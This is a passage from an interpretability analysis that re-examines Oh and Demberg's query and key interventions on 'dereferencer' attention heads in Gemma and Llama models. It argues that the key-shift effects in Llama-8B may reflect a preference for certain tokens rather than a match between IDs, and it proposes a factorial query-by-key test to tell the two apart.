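An attention shift of 2.66 multiplies the ratio between the two pairs' weights by about 14. The last row is the best evidence for a match, because two shifts that are each effective alone almost cancel in attention when combined. They cancel less completely in the answer, where the remaining logit shift is about three times the shift from the random direction.

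Changing the keys at the box tokens redirects attention but hardly affects the answer. Oh and Demberg suggest that box tokens help select the pair, while object tokens are more closely tied to reading out the answer. That makes sense because the value at an object token can supply the object itself.

### The other three models

Each cell gives the attention shift, logit shift and switch rate, in that order.

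| What changes | Gemma-12B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.12 / −0.69 / 0.08 | −0.10 / 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 1.02 / 0.12 |
| Queries | 0.26 / 0.41 / 0.04 | −0.46 / 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.83 / 0.06 |
| Keys, boxes and objects | 0.29 / 0.10 / 0.14 | 1.32 / 1.03 / 0.30 | 1.20 / 2.92 / 0.36 |
| Keys, boxes only | −0.33 / −0.05 / 0.12 | 2.23 / 0.06 / 0.37 | 1.59 / −0.02 / 0.40 |
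| Keys, objects only | 0.87 / 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.78 / 2.70 / 0.26 |
| Queries and keys | −0.04 / −0.49 / 0.08 | 1.69 / 0.95 / 0.34 | 0.98 / 1.05 / 0.27 |

Oh and Demberg see a weaker version of the Gemma-9B pattern in Gemma-12B. The averages have the right signs, but the query shift changed the most-attended pair less often than a shift in a random direction did. The choice of heads may be one reason, because the 29 dereferencers in Gemma-12B include one in the first layer, where the query at the colon can't yet contain any information about the boxes. The claim that the Gemma family shares a clear query-key match therefore depends mostly on Gemma-9B.

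In both Llama models, only the key shift redirects attention, and it still does so when the query shifts too. Llama-3B's lower accuracy doesn't explain this, because the results barely changed when the researchers kept only the prompts the model answered correctly.

The results for Llama-8B's answers are less clear than those for its attention. Adding the query shift to the key shift lowered the logit shift from 2.92 to 1.05, close to the 1.02 for a random direction. The query shift may therefore have some effect in this model, even though none was visible when it was applied alone.

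### Match or preference?

After a shift on both sides, the dot product of a query and a key is

$$(q + \Delta q)^\top (k + \Delta k) = q^\top k + \Delta q^\top k + q^\top \Delta k + \Delta q^\top \Delta k$$

The third term is the effect of changing the key alone. It is large if the key change suits this particular query, but also if it suits every query. If $\bar{q}$ is the average query over all the questions,

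$$q^\top \Delta k = \bar{q}^\top \Delta k + (q - \bar{q})^\top \Delta k$$

The first part is the same whatever the question is about, so it biases attention toward certain tokens. Only the second part can contribute to a match.

For example, here are the scores of two heads that both attend to pair 1 when the question requires pair 1:

| Question requires | Matching head: pair 1, pair 2 | Head with a preference: pair 1, pair 2 |
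|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Exchanging the two keys under the first question makes both heads switch to pair 2. But the second head attends to pair 1 even when the question requires pair 2, so it isn't retrieving by ID.

The combined shift can separate these cases. Suppose that each pair has one token, so that $\Delta R$ is exactly the change in the difference between the two scores. Write the original advantage of pair $i$ over pair $j$ as $p + m$, where $p$ is the preference, which is the same under both queries, and $m$ is the match, which reverses when the query changes from $i$ to $j$. If the shifts exchange the IDs perfectly, the results should be:

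| What changes | Advantage of pair $i$ afterwards | Attention shift $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | $p - m$ | $2m$ |
| Keys of both pairs | $-p - m$ | $2p + 2m$ |
| Queries and keys of both pairs | $-p + m$ | $2p$ |

Changing both the queries and the keys restores the match between them and leaves only the reversed preference. The result of changing both should therefore equal the result of changing only the keys minus the result of changing only the queries.

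This prediction assumes that the combined condition changes the keys of both pairs. Oh and Demberg say they apply both interventions together, but then describe a key shift only at the original pair. If they had shifted only those keys, both pairs would have the ID $j$, and neither would have an advantage from its ID. The attention shift would be $p + m$, half the result for keys alone, so even a perfectly matching head would show a positive shift instead of a cancellation.

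The published numbers suggest which version they ran.

| Model | Combined result, measured | Predicted if both pairs' keys change | Predicted if only pair $i$'s keys change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.12 | −0.58 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-12B | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3B | 1.69 | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.60 |

The first prediction is closer in all four models, so the keys of both pairs probably changed. The calculation ignores that each pair has several tokens and that editing one head can affect later heads. These omissions may explain the error in Gemma-9B.

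Taken at face value, the shifts in Llama-8B give a match effect, $2m$, of only 0.18, which is no larger than the effect of a random direction, and a preference effect, $2p$, of 0.98. This is evidence of a preference for the original pair's tokens. Because that preference ignores the question, it can't retrieve the right object, so the shifts aren't evidence that binding is in the keys.

Keys alone can't select the right pair, because the question comes after the list of boxes, so the keys in the list are the same for every question. If a head attends to the hat for one question and to the map for another, the difference must be in its query. Llama-8B answers 99% of the questions correctly, so some of its heads must have queries that select a pair, by ID or in another way.

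### Why the query shift may fail in Llama

The preference in Llama-8B is puzzling because it should average to zero over balanced prompts. A head with a preference for pair 1 over pair 2 has a positive $p$ when pair 1 is the original and an equally negative $p$ when pair 2 is. If each pair is the original in half of the test prompts, and those prompts resemble the ones used to estimate the shifts, the average query and key results should be equal, but in Llama-8B they are 0.18 for queries and 1.20 for keys.

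An uneven choice of pairs would explain this. For instance, if the tests more often moved the lookup from a later pair to an earlier one, a general preference for recent tokens would produce a positive $p$. Separate results for each combination of original and counterfactual pair would show whether this happened.

A **poorly estimated query direction** could also explain the results. Suppose there is no preference, but the query shift covers only 15% of the real difference between queries for the two pairs. If the key shift has an effect of 1.20, the query shift would have an effect of 0.18 and the combined shift an effect of 1.02. These values almost exactly match the measured results, so the three conditions can't distinguish a preference from a poorly estimated query shift.

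*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides independent evidence that mean differences transfer poorly in Llama. Zhou gave models lists of four facts, such as what each of four people eats, and averaged the change in the final token's residual stream when the question moves from one fact to another. Zhou then added this average to the residual stream for a question about a new list. If the difference transfers, the models should answer with the fact at the corresponding place in the new list.

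| What changes at the final token | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference added | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random direction added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| State replaced by the same prompt's state for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

So Llama's final token does carry information about which fact to look up. On a separate set of prompts, applying the average difference made Llama select the intended fact in 25.8% of cases, while copying the whole state from a different list did so in 51.3%. The gap was larger after layers 17 to 21, where the average difference worked less than 1% of the time and copying the whole state worked 30 to 36% of the time.

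Five of the 25 dereferencers in Llama-8B read the residual stream in that range, so this failure could affect only some of them. Zhou's edits also change everything that later components read from the final token, while Oh and Demberg edited the queries of selected heads.

The averages also depend on labelling the IDs correctly. When one fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple", Zhou found that vectors chosen by the order of the facts worked in 12.1% of Llama cases and 65.3% of Qwen cases, while vectors chosen by the order of the names never worked. The swap task could have a similar problem, because some heads may encode the box in the question and others the pair that now holds the answer. Averaging all their queries by pair could blur the information about the box.

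Keys shared by several heads could make the key shift look stronger. In Llama-8B, four query heads share each key head, compared with two in Gemma-9B. According to the published list of heads, the 25 dereferencers in Llama-8B use 20 key heads, which serve 80 query heads. The 17 dereferencers in Gemma-9B use 16 key heads, which serve 32. If Oh and Demberg edited the shared keys, the Llama edit also affected 55 query heads that are not dereferencers, and some of those heads could have changed the answer.

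Sharing key heads would affect the measured attention less directly, since $\Delta R$ covers only the dereferencers. But three dereferencers in the same layer of Llama-8B share one key head, so code that adds the shift once for each dereferencer would move the shared key three times as far as intended. Editing a separate copy of the keys for each query head would avoid both problems.

Oh and Demberg acknowledge non-linear codes as a limitation. The ID might be stored in a way that depends on the rest of the context, in which case averages over many contexts would miss part of it. This could explain the small effects in Gemma-12B. It explains Llama's asymmetry less well, because with balanced prompts the query and key results depend on the same two average differences, so losing part of the code in averaging would weaken both.

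Llama might also rely more on matching words than on matching IDs, using the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described. Shifting the query ID would then have little effect. But the words would still match after the IDs in the keys changed, so lexical matching wouldn't explain why the key shift works.

Other experiments suggest that at least some Llama models have query IDs. In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found that queries and keys for the same list position form aligned clusters. In Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues redirected retrieval by patching only the pointer. These tasks don't include a swap, so the Llama dereferencers could still work differently when the contents of boxes change.

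### Crossing every query with every key

A factorial experiment would separate match from preference by measuring every combination of query ID and key ID. With three boxes, each head has a table of nine average scores. If $S_{ab}$ is the average score of a query with ID $a$ and a key with ID $b$, then

$$S_{ab} = \mu + r_a + c_b + m_{ab}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The row effect $r_a$ raises all the scores for one query equally, so the softmax removes it. The column effect $c_b$ is a preference for one pair under every query. What remains, $m_{ab}$, is the interaction, and a head that matches IDs should have its highest values where $a = b$. For two IDs, the test reduces to

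$$S_{11} + S_{22} - S_{12} - S_{21}$$

This is 4 for the matching head in the example above and 0 for the head with a preference.

The trace of the contrastive covariance summarizes this interaction. When every ID is equally common, the row and column effects cancel in the trace, leaving only the match. The full table also shows whether all the IDs match or only one does.

Oh and Demberg have nearly everything needed for a first version, because they estimated three mean queries and three mean keys for each head. When queries and keys come from unrelated prompts, their average dot product is the dot product of their averages. The nine scores are therefore the dot products of each mean query with each mean key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Computing them requires no further runs of the model, although the prompts should have the same length so that rotary position has the same effect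 in each.

A second table should take its queries and keys from the same prompt. The researcher would keep the description and the swap fixed, ask about each box in turn, and record the scores for all three pairs. Every word should appear equally often in every place. This table would include matches that depend on the words or the context, which the first table averages out.

| Unrelated prompts | Same prompt | Likely explanation |
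|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | The head uses IDs that many contexts share |
| No match | Match | The head matches on words or on a context-dependent code |
| No match | No match | The head doesn't select the pair, though it may prefer some tokens |

The first outcome in Llama-8B would point to uneven test pairs or a problem with the editing method. The second would explain why a shared query shift has little effect, and the third would mean that other heads determine the pair.

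These tables describe scores, so the last step is to intervene in the same nine combinations of query ID and key ID. For each query ID, the researcher would test both the mean shift and whole queries inserted from prompts with other words, combining each with every key ID. Whole queries remove any lexical match with the original pair, which a mean shift leaves in place. Inserting a query with the same ID from another prompt would show how much the replacement itself disturbs the head. If a head matches on ID, attention in all nine combinations should go to the pair whose key has the inserted query's ID.
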